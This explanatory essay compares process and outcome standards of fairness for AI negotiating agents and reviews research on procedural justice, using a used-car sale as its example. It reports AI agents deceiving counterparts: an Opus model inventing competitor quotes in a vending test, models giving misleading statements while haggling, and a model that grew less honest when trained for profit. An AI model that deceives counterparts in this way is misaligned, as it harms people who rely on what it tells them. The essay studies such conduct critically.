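# Fair Process or Fair Division: Two Standards for AI Negotiators

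## What is the difference between a fair process and a fair division?

Negotiation is how parties settle terms when each wants something different and none can impose its wishes. People often send someone else to negotiate for them, such as a lawyer, an estate agent or a diplomat. An AI agent, here a program built on a language model that exchanges messages and can commit to a deal, can now take the same role. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week office market in which such agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals, without consulting anyone once bargaining had begun. Other agents bargain directly with a person. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), a customer of BMW Toronto agreed by text message to sell his 2021 X3 back to "Quinn", a chatbot he took for an employee.

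A fair process depends on the negotiator's conduct, such as whether it told the truth and whether the other side had time to think, while a fair division depends on how the two sides ended up sharing the gains. The same sale can meet one standard and fail the other, so whoever builds or hires the agent has to decide which standard matters.

### The vocabulary of a bargain

The *principal* is the person or firm an agent negotiates for. The *counterpart* is the other party to the bargain, to whom the agent does not answer. In Toronto, the dealership was the principal and the car's owner was the counterpart.

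Each party has a *reservation value*, the worst price it would still accept. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course handout, places it at the point where a party's best alternative to an agreement becomes preferable to continuing the talks. For example, a seller who holds a firm offer of $4,000 from a dealer has no reason to take $3,900 from anyone else.

When the buyer's limit is above the seller's, every price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. Negotiation teachers call these prices the bargaining range, or the zone of possible agreement. When the buyer's limit is below the seller's, the range is negative, and the parties will not settle unless one changes its limit.

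The *surplus* is the gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation values. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models haggling with each other, illustrates it with a bag of rice. The buyer could get the rice elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so a trade between them creates a surplus of $1.00, which the price divides. If the seller's reservation value is *s*, the buyer's is *b* and the price is *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. These gains always add up to *b* − *s*, so a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing the total.

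That holds when price is the only thing being negotiated. Rowe's handout gives the example of a house seller who does not care about the curtains and a buyer who would love to keep them; including them in the sale increases the total gain. But as Albin (1992) points out in *Fairness Issues in Negotiation*, even this kind of cooperative bargaining has to end with somebody dividing the joint gains.

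### Four sales of one car

Suppose an AI agent is selling a used car for a principal who would take $4,000. The buyer, a person acting alone, would pay up to $6,000. Neither side knows the other's limit. The surplus is $2,000, and the sale could go in any of these ways:

| How the agent got the price | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Process standard | Outcome standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
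| Honest, clear, unhurried exchange | $5,900 | $1,900 | $100 | Fair | Unfair |
| Invented a rival buyer | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Unfair | Fair |
| Honest, clear, unhurried exchange | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Fair | Fair |
| Invented a rival buyer | $5,900 | $1,900 | $100 | Unfair | Unfair |

A *process standard* judges the agent by how it reached the agreement, while an *outcome standard* judges it by how the price divided the surplus between the two parties. Economists have several formulas for a fair division. The table uses the simplest, an equal split, which gives $5,000 here.

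The two standards lead to the same judgment when the agent sells honestly at $5,000 and when it lies to get $5,900. They conflict in the other two sales. In the honest sale at $5,900, the buyer heard the truth, understood the terms, took a night to think and paid $100 less than his limit. He is better off than he would be without the car. This is a *lopsided deal*, in which both sides gain but one gets nearly all of the surplus (here, 95%). Albin notes that people tend to see such results as unfair, even though negotiation teachers tell each party to measure its success against its own alternative.

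In the $5,000 sale, the buyer got half the surplus, but he raised his offer because of an invented rival. Without the lie, he might have held out at $4,600 and got the car. If so, the lie cost him $400, and anyone who checks only the final division will miss the loss because $5,000 is exactly the midpoint.

Both of these sales have rough equivalents among real AI agents. In Project Deal, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, sold a broken folding bike for $65. In a parallel run under the same rules, an agent on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike for the same owner to the same buyer for $38. Across items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants saw both models' deals as even-handed. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the even-handed middle, they gave Opus's deals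 an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Each party's share of the surplus cannot be determined from the prices alone, but the price differences show that it can shift substantially without any visible change in the process.

An experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues shows that a negotiator can mislead the other side and still get the smaller share. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In each round both sides sent a message and a number, and if the bid reached the asking price they traded at the midpoint. In some trials only one side knew the other's limit. A separate model then scored the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Informed sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.09, which is about the level of "misleading but technically true", yet they took only 29% of the surplus while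 the buyers took 70%. All five models tested showed the same pattern. The uninformed side tended to open with bold offers, often beyond the other's real limit, while the informed side opened softly and conceded more. Two copies of a model trading groceries are quite different from a person buying a car, but in these trials, checking only whether the buyers got their share would have missed the deception.

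### What the process standard requires

The process standard has four parts: no deception, understandable terms, time to decide, and equal access to information. An agent can violate any one of these while meeting the other three.

Inventing a rival buyer is plainly deception, and AI agents already do it. Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers in a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

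Some negotiation scholars would be more lenient. Albin counts bargaining "without bluffing or deception" as part of fair behaviour, but she also reports a criterion from David Lax and James Sebenius that allows some lies. A party may misstate its own interests and alternatives if everyone knows and accepts, at least implicitly, that negotiators do this. Misstating facts about the goods is acceptable much more rarely. Her example is a rug seller who opens with an outrageous price. The buyer may fairly claim to have only $50 in his pocket, or lie about other sellers having better prices, but the seller may not hide that the rug is moth-eaten and not really Persian.

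The invented rival buyer is the same kind of lie as the rug buyer's invented cheaper seller, except that the seller's side tells it. So by this criterion it could be fair between two experienced hagglers. It is much harder to excuse in the car sale, where a private buyer who takes the agent's statements at face value has not agreed to bargain that way. The four-part standard is stricter and rules out both kinds of lie.

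Understandable terms are a separate requirement because an agent can confuse a buyer without saying anything false. Suppose the agent quotes $5,900 and sends a twelve-page contract. A clause on page nine, written in language the buyer cannot follow, makes him liable for an unpaid repair bill on the car. Every sentence in the contract is accurate, but he does not know what he is agreeing to pay.

If the agent announces that the price will lapse in ten minutes when the principal is in no hurry to sell, it denies the buyer time to decide, and perhaps to ring a mechanic or look up similar cars. The agent doesn't need that time, so the deadline puts pressure only on the buyer. Albin describes a common notion of fairness under which the parties should have equal control over deadlines, even if they are unequal in power.

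An agent selling a car denies the buyer equal access to information if it withholds a service record showing a worn gearbox because the buyer has not thought to ask, as in the moth-eaten rug example. The duty to disclose covers facts about the car and the terms of sale. It does not oblige the agent to reveal that its principal would take $4,000, and declining to answer that question is not lying. This distinction matters because if each side had to disclose its limit, both would know the whole surplus and would move straight to arguing over how to divide it.

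### How scholars divide up fairness

Negotiation researchers have drawn the line between process and outcome in several places. Albin divides fairness into four categories. *Structural* fairness concerns the conditions for the talks, such as who takes part, what is on the agenda, who has access to information and who sets the deadlines. *Process* fairness concerns how the parties treat each other once talks start, including whether they bluff. *Procedural* fairness, in her narrow sense, concerns the mechanism for reaching a result, such as matching concessions or tossing a coin. *Outcome* fairness concerns the agreement itself. In this scheme, the invented rival is a fault of process and the ten-minute deadline is closer to a fault of structure, so the four-part process standard covers matters that Albin separates. She concedes that her categories overlap and that most writers use "process"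 and "procedural" interchangeably.

Welsh (2004), in *Perceptions of Fairness in Negotiation*, uses only two categories of fairness, distributive and procedural, and examines how people judge each. For outcomes, she finds four competing principles: equal shares, more for whoever needs more, shares in proportion to contribution, and a generosity rule that nobody should end up with more than the others. In the car sale, equal shares would mean a price of $5,000. Need would favour whichever party is poorer. Contribution gives no clear answer, since the seller looked after the car and the buyer values it at $6,000.

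Self-interest makes the disagreement worse. Welsh describes an experiment in which pairs negotiated a settlement for a motorcyclist hit by a car. When people studied the facts and named a fair settlement before learning which side they would play, nearly all the pairs settled. When they knew their roles from the start, the "motorcyclists" tended to think a large award was fair and the "drivers" a small one, and the pairs had great difficulty settling.

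By contrast, Welsh reports striking agreement about process across workplaces, courts and countries. People want a chance to tell their story, signs that the listener has considered it, even-handedness, and dignified treatment. This gives some support to process standards, but most of the research concerned judges, arbitrators and managers, who decide a matter for other people, and a car sale has no such figure. The research also measured what makes a process *feel* fair. Courtesy and a patient hearing may be duties in their own right, but a buyer who received both still wouldn't know whether the rival was real.

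In *Justice and Fairness in Negotiation*, Druckman and Wagner (2016) list fair play, fair representation, transparency and voluntary decisions under procedural justice, and equality, proportionality, compensation and need under distributive justice. They also report a study by Albin and Druckman of twenty international environmental negotiations, in which the two kinds of justice were only weakly related. That fits the car example, where a fair process can occur without a fair division, or the reverse. However, Albin and Druckman studied which principles negotiators followed during the talks, so their results don't show how often a fair process leads to fair final terms.

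### Why the choice matters to a loyal agent

The agent selling the car works for the seller. Under a process standard, the seller can tell it to get the highest price it can by honest means, and if it gets $5,900, it has done its job well. The standard limits the agent's methods but not the price. It still costs the seller some money. The buyer may offer less once he knows about the worn gearbox, and he may hold out longer if the agent can't invent a rival buyer to pressure him. But the money the seller gives up depended on the buyer being misled, confused, rushed or uninformed.

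An outcome standard limits how much the agent may win, however well it behaves. If neither side may take more than 60% of the surplus, the price has to fall between $4,800 and $5,200. An agent that could honestly have sold at $5,900 must then give up at least $700 that the buyer was willing to pay, for the benefit of someone it does not work for. The seller could reasonably question whether the agent is representing them. But the rule also forbids a sale at $4,100, so it would protect a seller whose agent was weak. Some of the people Haiku represented in Anthropic's market might have welcomed that protection.

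Neither standard guarantees that the agent serves its principal well. Quinn, the dealership's chatbot, offered the customer in Toronto $27,162.79 for a car that the dealership valued at closer to $20,000. The sales manager said the chatbot had mistaken the customer's loan balance for the price to pay. The dealership first refused to honour the offer, then reinstated it after CBC News got in touch. The process failed because the customer didn't know he was dealing with a machine, but the dealership, the chatbot's principal, lost the money.

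Loyalty can also make the agent less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own bargaining profit, it struck better deals and became less honest, even though they had not asked it to deceive anyone.

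## When do people accept a deal that goes against them?

The honest sale at $5,900, in which the buyer keeps $100 of a $2,000 surplus, would meet a process standard. That doesn't settle how the buyer would react to the deal, or whether he would sign it, keep to it and buy from the same seller again. Psychologists have studied that kind of question since the early 1970s, beginning with trials, where a judge decides and somebody has to lose.

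### Trials in the laboratory

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the first systematic experiments and collected them in a 1975 book. They distinguished two kinds of control in a dispute. *Process control* is the chance to present evidence and arguments, and *decision control* is a say in the verdict. In an American-style adversary trial, each side's lawyer argues its case and the judge decides, so the parties keep process control and give up decision control. In the inquisitorial trial that Thibaut and Walker set up for comparison, an investigator gathered the evidence for both sides, and the parties had little control of either kind.

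In one experiment, participants faced a charge of business espionage in a made-up case. The experimenters led some of them to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and left the rest in doubt. Each participant then went through one of the two kinds of trial and heard a verdict. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the book in 1977, report that both participants and onlookers favoured the adversary trial. Students in England, France and Germany also favoured it when they could choose. Habit can hardly explain that preference in France and Germany, where courts work differently.

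In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980) studied how people judge the verdict itself. They led 111 male undergraduates to believe they were accused of something they knew they had not done. The students went through an adversary or a non-adversary trial and were then found innocent or guilty. They rated the verdict as fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased when it followed an adversary trial. This is the *fair process effect*, in which people rate the same outcome as fairer when the process seemed fair. Bobocel and Gosse's history of the field, *Procedural Justice* (2015), traces the name to a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues, who used it for the extra satisfaction people get from having a voice in a decision.

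An adversary trial differs from an inquisitorial one in several ways. To separate their effects, Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, put 99 male undergraduates who thought they were innocent through one of four procedures, ranging from a single investigator to a lawyer the defendant chose. Thibaut and Walker's book covers the same subject. According to Diamond and Zeisel's review, defendants' satisfaction rose by equal amounts when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on the defendant's side, and when the defendant had chosen the lawyer. Observers' satisfaction rose only when there were two lawyers.

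Diamond and Zeisel admired these experiments but doubted how widely the results applied. The participants were students, who may be less willing than other people to hand a decision to an authority. The inquisitorial trials were close to a parody of real European ones, in which opposing lawyers also contest the case. So the results are better evidence that people like having someone argue for them than that one country's courts are better than another's. Some of the earliest experiments also prohibited compromise, which limits what we can learn from them about bargaining.

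Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it might get them a better verdict. Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how people share out rewards, made much the same assumption but drew up a longer list of what a fair procedure needs. By his six rules, published in 1980, a procedure should:

- apply consistently across people and over time;
- keep out self-interest and prejudice;
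- rest on accurate information;
- give people a way to correct wrong decisions;
- reflect the concerns of everyone affected;
- fit people's ordinary moral standards.

Bobocel and Gosse note that most of Leventhal's ideas were speculative at the time, though later research gave them some support. For example, Jerald Greenberg asked managers in 1986 what had made their own performance reviews fair or unfair, and several of their answers matched Leventhal's rules.

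Leventhal was thinking of somebody who hands out rewards, so his rule against self-interest fits a negotiator badly. An agent selling a car can give accurate information and let the buyer correct a misunderstanding, but it can't set aside its principal's interest, so no loyal agent could bargain fairly if fairness required neutrality.

### A voice that changes nothing

People seem to want a voice in a decision for more than the chance to change the result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with students working on a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter fixed the target, some only after hearing that it was final, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke when nothing could change still rated it as fairer than those who never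 spoke did.

Having the chance to speak may matter more than using it. The thesis *Action or opportunity* describes an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but speaking up did not.

Students in a laboratory have little to lose, but researchers have also studied real litigants. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes New Jersey's introduction in the 1980s of informal arbitration hearings for car-accident claims of up to $15,000. The state hoped to relieve its courts, but few of these cases had ever gone to trial. The main effect was to reduce private settlements from 92% of cases to 45%. When researchers asked litigants why they wanted a hearing, the most popular reason was to "tell my side of the story", which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning and saving money.

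Litigants in a similar federal programme could reject the arbitrator's award and insist on a trial. MacCoun reports an analysis by Lind and three colleagues of these choices, pooled from district courts in nine states. They estimated how strongly acceptance depended on each factor, using standardised coefficients to put the factors on a common scale. The coefficient was 0.47 for how fair the litigant thought the procedure was and 0.20 for the size of the award. The litigants weren't randomly assigned to fair and unfair hearings, so the analysis can't prove that fair treatment caused them to accept. But it measures acceptance through decisions with real money at stake, rather than through questionnaires about satisfaction.

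In response to doubts about student samples, MacCoun says researchers have found the effect almost everywhere they have looked, including in traffic stops, tax audits, workplaces and criminal courts, and in most large industrial countries. Even defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied when they thought the authorities had been honest and unbiased. A meta-analysis of 190 studies at first seemed to show that laboratory and field results differed, but the apparent difference came from a statistical error.

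### When process matters most

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples and found that process and outcome jointly affect how people react to a decision. Reactions depended most on the fairness of the process when the outcome was bad, and most on the outcome when the process was unfair.

The car sale can illustrate the pattern. Suppose the buyer later learns how the agent behaved and what the seller would have taken, and then rates his satisfaction out of 10. These scores are invented:

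| | Price $5,000 | Price $5,900 | Effect of the worse price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair process | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Unfair process | 7 | 3 | −4 |

The unfair process lowers the buyer's score by one point at $5,000 but by four points at $5,900. If the effects of process and price added up, the buyer who was both misled and overcharged would score 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, but he scores 3. Statisticians call this three-point difference an interaction.

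One of the experiments in the review measured theft. Greenberg had 102 undergraduates do clerical work and paid some of them less than their work deserved. He also varied how well founded the stated basis for their pay was and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Then he measured how much money they took that wasn't theirs. Those who were both underpaid and unfairly treated stole the most. In another of his studies, 732 office employees faced a new smoking ban. The heaviest smokers had the most to lose, and a thorough explanation and a considerate manner made more difference to whether they accepted the ban. (Brockner and Wiesenfeld count explanations and courtesy as part of the process; later researchers measured them as separate factors.)

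The review covered layoffs, pay freezes, arbitration and job applications, and the pattern also appeared in samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. But it is less consistent than the figure of 45 suggests. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table lists studies that found a significant interaction on at least one main measure, and many had several measures. A study of 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them tested 18 possible interactions and found 5. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also mention several studies with no interaction and a few with the opposite one. They did not run a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different reactions, so there is no average effect size.

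Researchers most often found the opposite pattern when they measured how people felt about themselves. In a study of 69 undergraduates who had just received exam results, the results affected their self-esteem more when they thought the grading was fair.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four explanations for the main pattern. All four assume that people look for reasons mainly when something bad or unexpected happens, so a satisfied buyer pays less attention to the process.

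According to Folger's *referent cognitions theory*, people resent a result when they can easily imagine a better one and nothing about the process justifies the one they got. A buyer who finds out that the rival was invented can easily imagine having paid $4,600, but a better price is harder to imagine after an honest negotiation.

On the *self-interest* account, people use the fairness of a process to predict how well they will do in later decisions. Procedures tend to last, so a bad result under fair rules is easier to accept if the next one will probably be better. This makes sense for an employee whose boss will make many more decisions, but the account predicts a much weaker effect for somebody who buys one car from a stranger.

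*Group-value theory*, from Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler, holds that people judge their standing in a group by how others treat them, so a bad result hurts less if it doesn't come with an insult. It is uncertain whether courtesy from an AI agent would reassure anyone in this way, since a program has no obvious standing in the buyer's community.

Finally, according to *attribution theory*, people can blame a bad outcome on whoever ran a rigged process, but after a fair one they may have to blame themselves. That would also explain the exam results.

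These explanations can all be partly right, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld expect each to work better in some conditions than in others. The explanations based on resentment and blame seem the most relevant to a one-off sale between strangers, and both depend on the buyer finding out what happened.

### Bargaining without a judge

When two people negotiate the price of a used car, no authority decides the outcome, either of them can walk away, and few rules govern how they talk. Hollander-Blumoff (2010), in *Just Negotiation*, asks whether procedural justice has any meaning in such a setting. An economist might say it doesn't, because people who found the terms unacceptable would not have agreed to them.

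She answers that people either accept a deal or refuse it, while fairness comes in degrees. She illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A split of $6 and $4 may be fair enough to accept, even though $5 each may seem fairer. Similarly, two people can both sign a contract but differ in how willingly they keep to it.

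She also argues that process could matter even more in negotiation than in court. According to fairness heuristic theory, people who can't tell whether their outcome was good judge it by the process instead. Negotiations are often secret, and there are few other deals to compare against. The car buyer never sees the $4,000 figure, so the agent's conduct is some of the best evidence he has about the price.

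Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2008), in *Procedural justice in negotiation*, tested these ideas in two studies where law students played opposing lawyers negotiating a contract dispute. The students then rated how fair the process was and how fair and favourable the terms were. The researchers measured acceptance by asking students how strongly they would recommend the agreement to their client and how likely they thought it was to work out well in the long term.

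Students who thought the process was fair were more enthusiastic about recommending the settlement, and they found the talks more pleasant and collaborative. Students were also more enthusiastic about a settlement when they thought it was favourable, and when they thought the division was fair.

In the first study, the students mostly had to divide a fixed sum, and their ratings of the process were unrelated to how much money they got. In the second study, the two sides could increase the total by finding terms that one valued more than the other, like the curtains in Rowe's house sale. When the process was fairer, the two sides also tended to exchange more information, make larger joint gains and divide the surplus more evenly.

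Hollander-Blumoff concludes that fair treatment does not systematically "bamboozle" people into accepting poor outcomes. On average, the students who felt fairly treated did not get worse settlements. But the results imply that, of two students with equally poor settlements, the one with the fairer opponent would tend to recommend the deal to the client more warmly.

The first study found no link between fairness ratings and money, which is some evidence against a common objection to this research, that people call a process fair because they won. If winning were the only reason, the ratings should have risen with the money. This doesn't settle the matter, because students may not have known how well they had done, and their opinion of the terms could still have influenced their opinion of the process. Both studies were correlational, so they can't show which opinion came first. The students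 also had no real clients, so nobody could check whether the agreements would have lasted.

Hollander-Blumoff describes a study in which, six months after mediation, the perceived fairness of the process better predicted whether people were keeping to the agreement than their happiness with its terms did. Because a mediator was present, the study is only partly comparable to a private sale. In a simulated business negotiation without a third party, participants were more willing to deal with the same person again if they found the process fairer or thought they had got a better outcome.

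People also disagree about how fair negotiation is. Hollander-Blumoff cites research in which three of four American ethnic groups preferred it to other ways of resolving a dispute, largely because they thought it was fair. But many of the New Jersey litigants left private settlement once they could get a hearing. The sociologist Linda Molm and her colleagues found that people saw negotiated exchanges as less fair than a simple back-and-forth of favours. Molm argues that openly opposed interests encourage each side to think badly of the other.

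### Leaving it to chance

A lottery offers a cleaner test because the experimenter can change the procedure without changing the final division, and because it involves no courtesy, explanation or chance to speak. *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) uses lotteries to separate the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of an allocation.

In one game, a random draw set a proposed division of money, which the recipient could accept or refuse. Players accepted a lopsided division more readily from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. The money on offer was the same, so only the odds could explain the difference.

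Bolton and colleagues also used a game in which two players both wanted to reach an agreement but preferred different ones. One player proposed an agreement and the other responded. In some versions the proposer could suggest an equal split, and in others an unbiased lottery. They found similar patterns of acceptance and refusal in both cases, so the lottery was an acceptable substitute for an equal split. None of the economic models of fairness available at the time predicted all of these results.

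The two sides could toss a coin to decide whether the car sells for $4,100 or $5,900. With a fair coin, the average price is 0.5 × $4,100 + 0.5 × $5,900 = $5,000, the midpoint. With a coin that lands on $5,900 nine times out of ten, the average is $5,720. A buyer who ends up paying $5,900 has lost the same amount with either coin, but the fair coin gave him an equal chance of paying $4,100.

The lottery results support a process standard less strongly than they first appear to. An unbiased draw is a fair procedure, but it also divides the *expected* surplus equally, so people who accept its results may still care about the division, but judge it before the draw. In the $5,900 sale, the agent told the truth and gave the buyer time, but nothing guaranteed him an even chance of a good price.

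Procedures can also affect what people do after the division. In the Vendetta Game, players can take each other's assets, although doing so is costly and counterproductive. Players took more when the inequality between them came from an unfair procedure than when the same inequality came from a fair one. Even players who had benefited from the unfair procedure took more.

### What negotiators notice

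Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) compared how people judge an authority with how they judge someone they are dealing with directly. In one study, students from the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a real conflict. In another, American and Japanese students rated ways of resolving an imaginary one. Trust in the other person's good intentions was more closely tied to perceived fairness when that person was a third party. According to Hollander-Blumoff's account, neutrality and respect mattered more between the disputants themselves.

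The law students in her research with Tyler differed on both points. Their fairness judgements depended on trust, voice and respectful treatment but not on neutrality. She finds this plausible because a lawyer who acted neutrally might be failing the client. If she is right, Leventhal's rule against self-interest is less of a problem for a loyal agent, since people can see an openly partisan opponent as fair.

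All of this evidence comes from people's own reports of how others treated them. A later classroom exercise compared such reports with what negotiators actually did. In it, 414 first-year law students acted as lawyers for a homeowner or a contractor, and trained coders watched videos of 107 of the negotiations and counted interruptions, hostile remarks, deceptions and disclosures.

Students rated the process as fairer when the other side treated them politely, and this held for both the students' own ratings of that treatment and the coders' counts of behavior. Ratings of the other side's courtesy had a correlation of 0.46 with ratings of the overall process, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.35 for both being heard and trust. The coders' counts were less strongly related, but students rated the process as less fair when the other side interrupted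 more (0.24) or was more contentious (0.18).

Neither the deceptions the coders counted nor the sharing of important information was significantly related to how fair the other side found the process. The coders didn't agree well with each other about these behaviours, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, there is a reason to expect this result, since people don't notice when a lie succeeds. Honesty and equal access to information are two of the four parts of the process standard, and the two that a counterpart is least able to judge from the conversation.

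Some honest behaviour was even associated with lower ratings. When either side brought up the likely result of arbitration, both tended to see the process as less fair. This is roughly like an agent truthfully telling the car buyer that another buyer is interested. Talks that were already going badly may have led to more discussion of arbitration, but the use of outside standards was not reliably associated with higher ratings.

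The students also seem to have judged their opponents partly by themselves. Their ratings of their own courtesy correlated at 0.69 with their ratings of the other side's courtesy, while the two sides' ratings of the same person's courtesy correlated at only 0.34. If an agent surveyed its counterparts about fairness, their answers would therefore reflect their own behaviour as well as the agent's.

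People in these negotiation studies bargained with other people, and they may react differently to an AI agent. In Project Deal, people's sense of fairness also didn't track the prices, but they were judging deals that agents had made for them. The results therefore don't show how people would react if they negotiated with an AI themselves and lost.

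## Are fair rules, honest explanation and respect separate duties?

In that classroom exercise, how fair students found the process was linked to the other side's manners but not to its honesty. "Process" therefore covers things that can vary separately. Psychologists who study fairness at work usually distinguish three kinds of fairness besides that of the outcome. *Procedural justice*, in the narrow sense, means fair decision rules, such as consistency, a chance to be heard and a chance to correct errors. *Informational justice* means giving truthful, adequate and timely explanations. *Interpersonal justice* means treating the other person with respect and without pressure or insult.

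### How psychologists separated them

Thibaut, Walker and Leventhal had mostly written about rules. In 1986 the management scholars Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that people also care how somebody applies the rules. For example, a manager can follow a company's appraisal procedure exactly and still sneer at the employee. Bies and Moag called fairness in applying the rules *interactional* justice.

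*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) reports that Bies and Moag had presented interactional justice as a third type of justice, alongside outcomes and procedures, but that Bies had withdrawn the claim by 1990. Many researchers then measured rules and treatment on a single scale. In 1993 Jerald Greenberg, who ran the studies of theft and the smoking ban, proposed splitting interactional justice into explanation and respect. He thought that considerate treatment mainly makes a bad outcome easier to bear, while an explanation helps people judge the procedure behind it.

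Jason Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire measures outcomes, rules, explanation and respect separately. Its questions about rules draw on voice and on Leventhal's list. In *Does Justice Need to be in the Eyes of Both Beholders?*, Kleshinski, Wilson and colleagues (2023) adapted the respect and explanation scales for negotiators, with four statements on respect and five on explanation. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "The other negotiator treated me with respect" and "The other negotiator was candid in communications with me."

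Researchers use factor analysis to check whether such scales measure different things. If people saw respect and candour as the same thing, their answers to all nine statements would rise and fall together. Colquitt tested his questionnaire at a university and in a workplace, and a model with four factors fitted the answers best. Kleshinski and colleagues found that merging respect and information made their model fit worse. In *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010) also found four dimensions among public-sector workers, with signs that voice might form a fifth.

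The factors are still closely related. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) combined results from 493 samples of employees. The corrected figures in this table estimate how strong each correlation would be if the questionnaires measured perfectly:

| Perceptions compared | Correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and respect | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Rules and explanation | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Rules and respect | 0.50 | 0.59 |
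| Outcome and rules | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Outcome and explanation | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Outcome and respect | 0.37 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.74 means that explanation and respect share about 55% of their variation (0.74² ≈ 0.55). They also predict much the same behaviour. Their corrected correlations with voluntary helpfulness at work were 0.42 for explanation and 0.43 for respect, and both correlated at 0.16 with job performance. An employer who only wanted to predict staff behaviour might not need to measure both.

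But two duties can be separate even if people usually keep or break them together. A manager who explains decisions properly is probably polite as well, and employees may give a manager they like high marks for everything. These qualities might not go together in an AI agent. A developer can train a program to be polite to everyone without training it to be forthcoming, so a buyer who infers honesty from good manners may be relying on a pattern he learned from people.

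### Pay cuts and theft

Questionnaires record what people think of their treatment. To find out what people would do about it, Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, followed three American factories with the same owner for 30 weeks. After losing two large contracts, the company cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants to avoid layoffs. Pay at the third stayed the same.

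Greenberg chose at random how employees at each of the two plants with pay cuts would be told. At one plant, the company president held a 90-minute meeting, showed charts of the lost revenue, explained that the cut would prevent layoffs, and spent about an hour answering questions, expressing regret with each answer. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in a meeting of about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, and offered to answer one or two questions before catching a plane.

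The company estimated theft each week from the share of inventory, such as tools and supplies, missing for no known reason. Staff who didn't know Greenberg's hypotheses did the counting. During the pay cut, this share averaged 8.9% at the plant with the poor explanation, 5.7% at the plant with the full one, and 3.7% at the plant where pay had not changed. The plants did not differ significantly before or after the cut. Losses exceeded those at the unchanged plant by 5.2 percentage points at the plant with the poor explanation and by 2.0 points, about 60% less, at the plant with the full one.

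Complete questionnaires from 143 workers showed a similar pattern. Both groups lost the same 15% of their pay, but workers who got the poor explanation rated the fairness of their pay during the cut at 40.2 on a scale from 20 to 90, compared with 59.6 for those who got the full explanation. Twelve of the 52 workers still at the plant given the poor explanation resigned during the cut, compared with one at the other two plants combined.

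These are large differences, but the president gave more information than the vice president, showed more regret, stayed longer and held a higher rank. Greenberg acknowledges that he can't tell which of these mattered. He also had only one plant for each treatment, so workers at one plant may already have been more likely to steal or quit.

His laboratory follow-up, *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (1993), dealt with the first problem. In the theft experiment it reports, Greenberg varied the information undergraduates received about their pay separately from how considerately the experimenter treated them. He could therefore measure the effect of each while holding the other constant. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that explanation and respect have independent effects.

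*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that perceptions of procedural justice helped to explain how much theft employees had observed, but perceptions of interactional justice did not. Surveying employees about observed theft is different from measuring missing stock, but this result is a reason not to assume that a kind explanation will always reduce stealing.

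### Three duties in the car sale

For an agent selling a car, fair rules mean telling buyers how the sale will work, running it that way, and applying the same rules to all of them. Honest explanation means telling the truth about the car and the terms, clearly and early enough for the buyer to use it. Respect means neither insulting the buyer nor wearing him down.

Suppose an agent answers every message promptly, thanks the buyer for his patience and follows the same steps with everybody. It also withholds the repair history, which shows a worn gearbox. The agent has been courteous and consistent, but the buyer doesn't know that the gearbox is worn.

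A truthful agent selling a car might send a buyer the repair history on the first day and then message him forty times overnight. Each message contains an accurate fact about the car and a remark about how long he is taking to decide. The agent does the same to all its buyers. It has met its duties to explain and to be consistent, but it has treated him badly.

An agent can also be truthful and polite while changing its rules from one buyer to the next. It might let one buyer reserve a car for three days with a refundable deposit, then politely and accurately tell another that his deposit is non-refundable. The second buyer has all the facts about his own deal and plenty of time to consider them, but he can't tell from his conversation that someone else got better terms.

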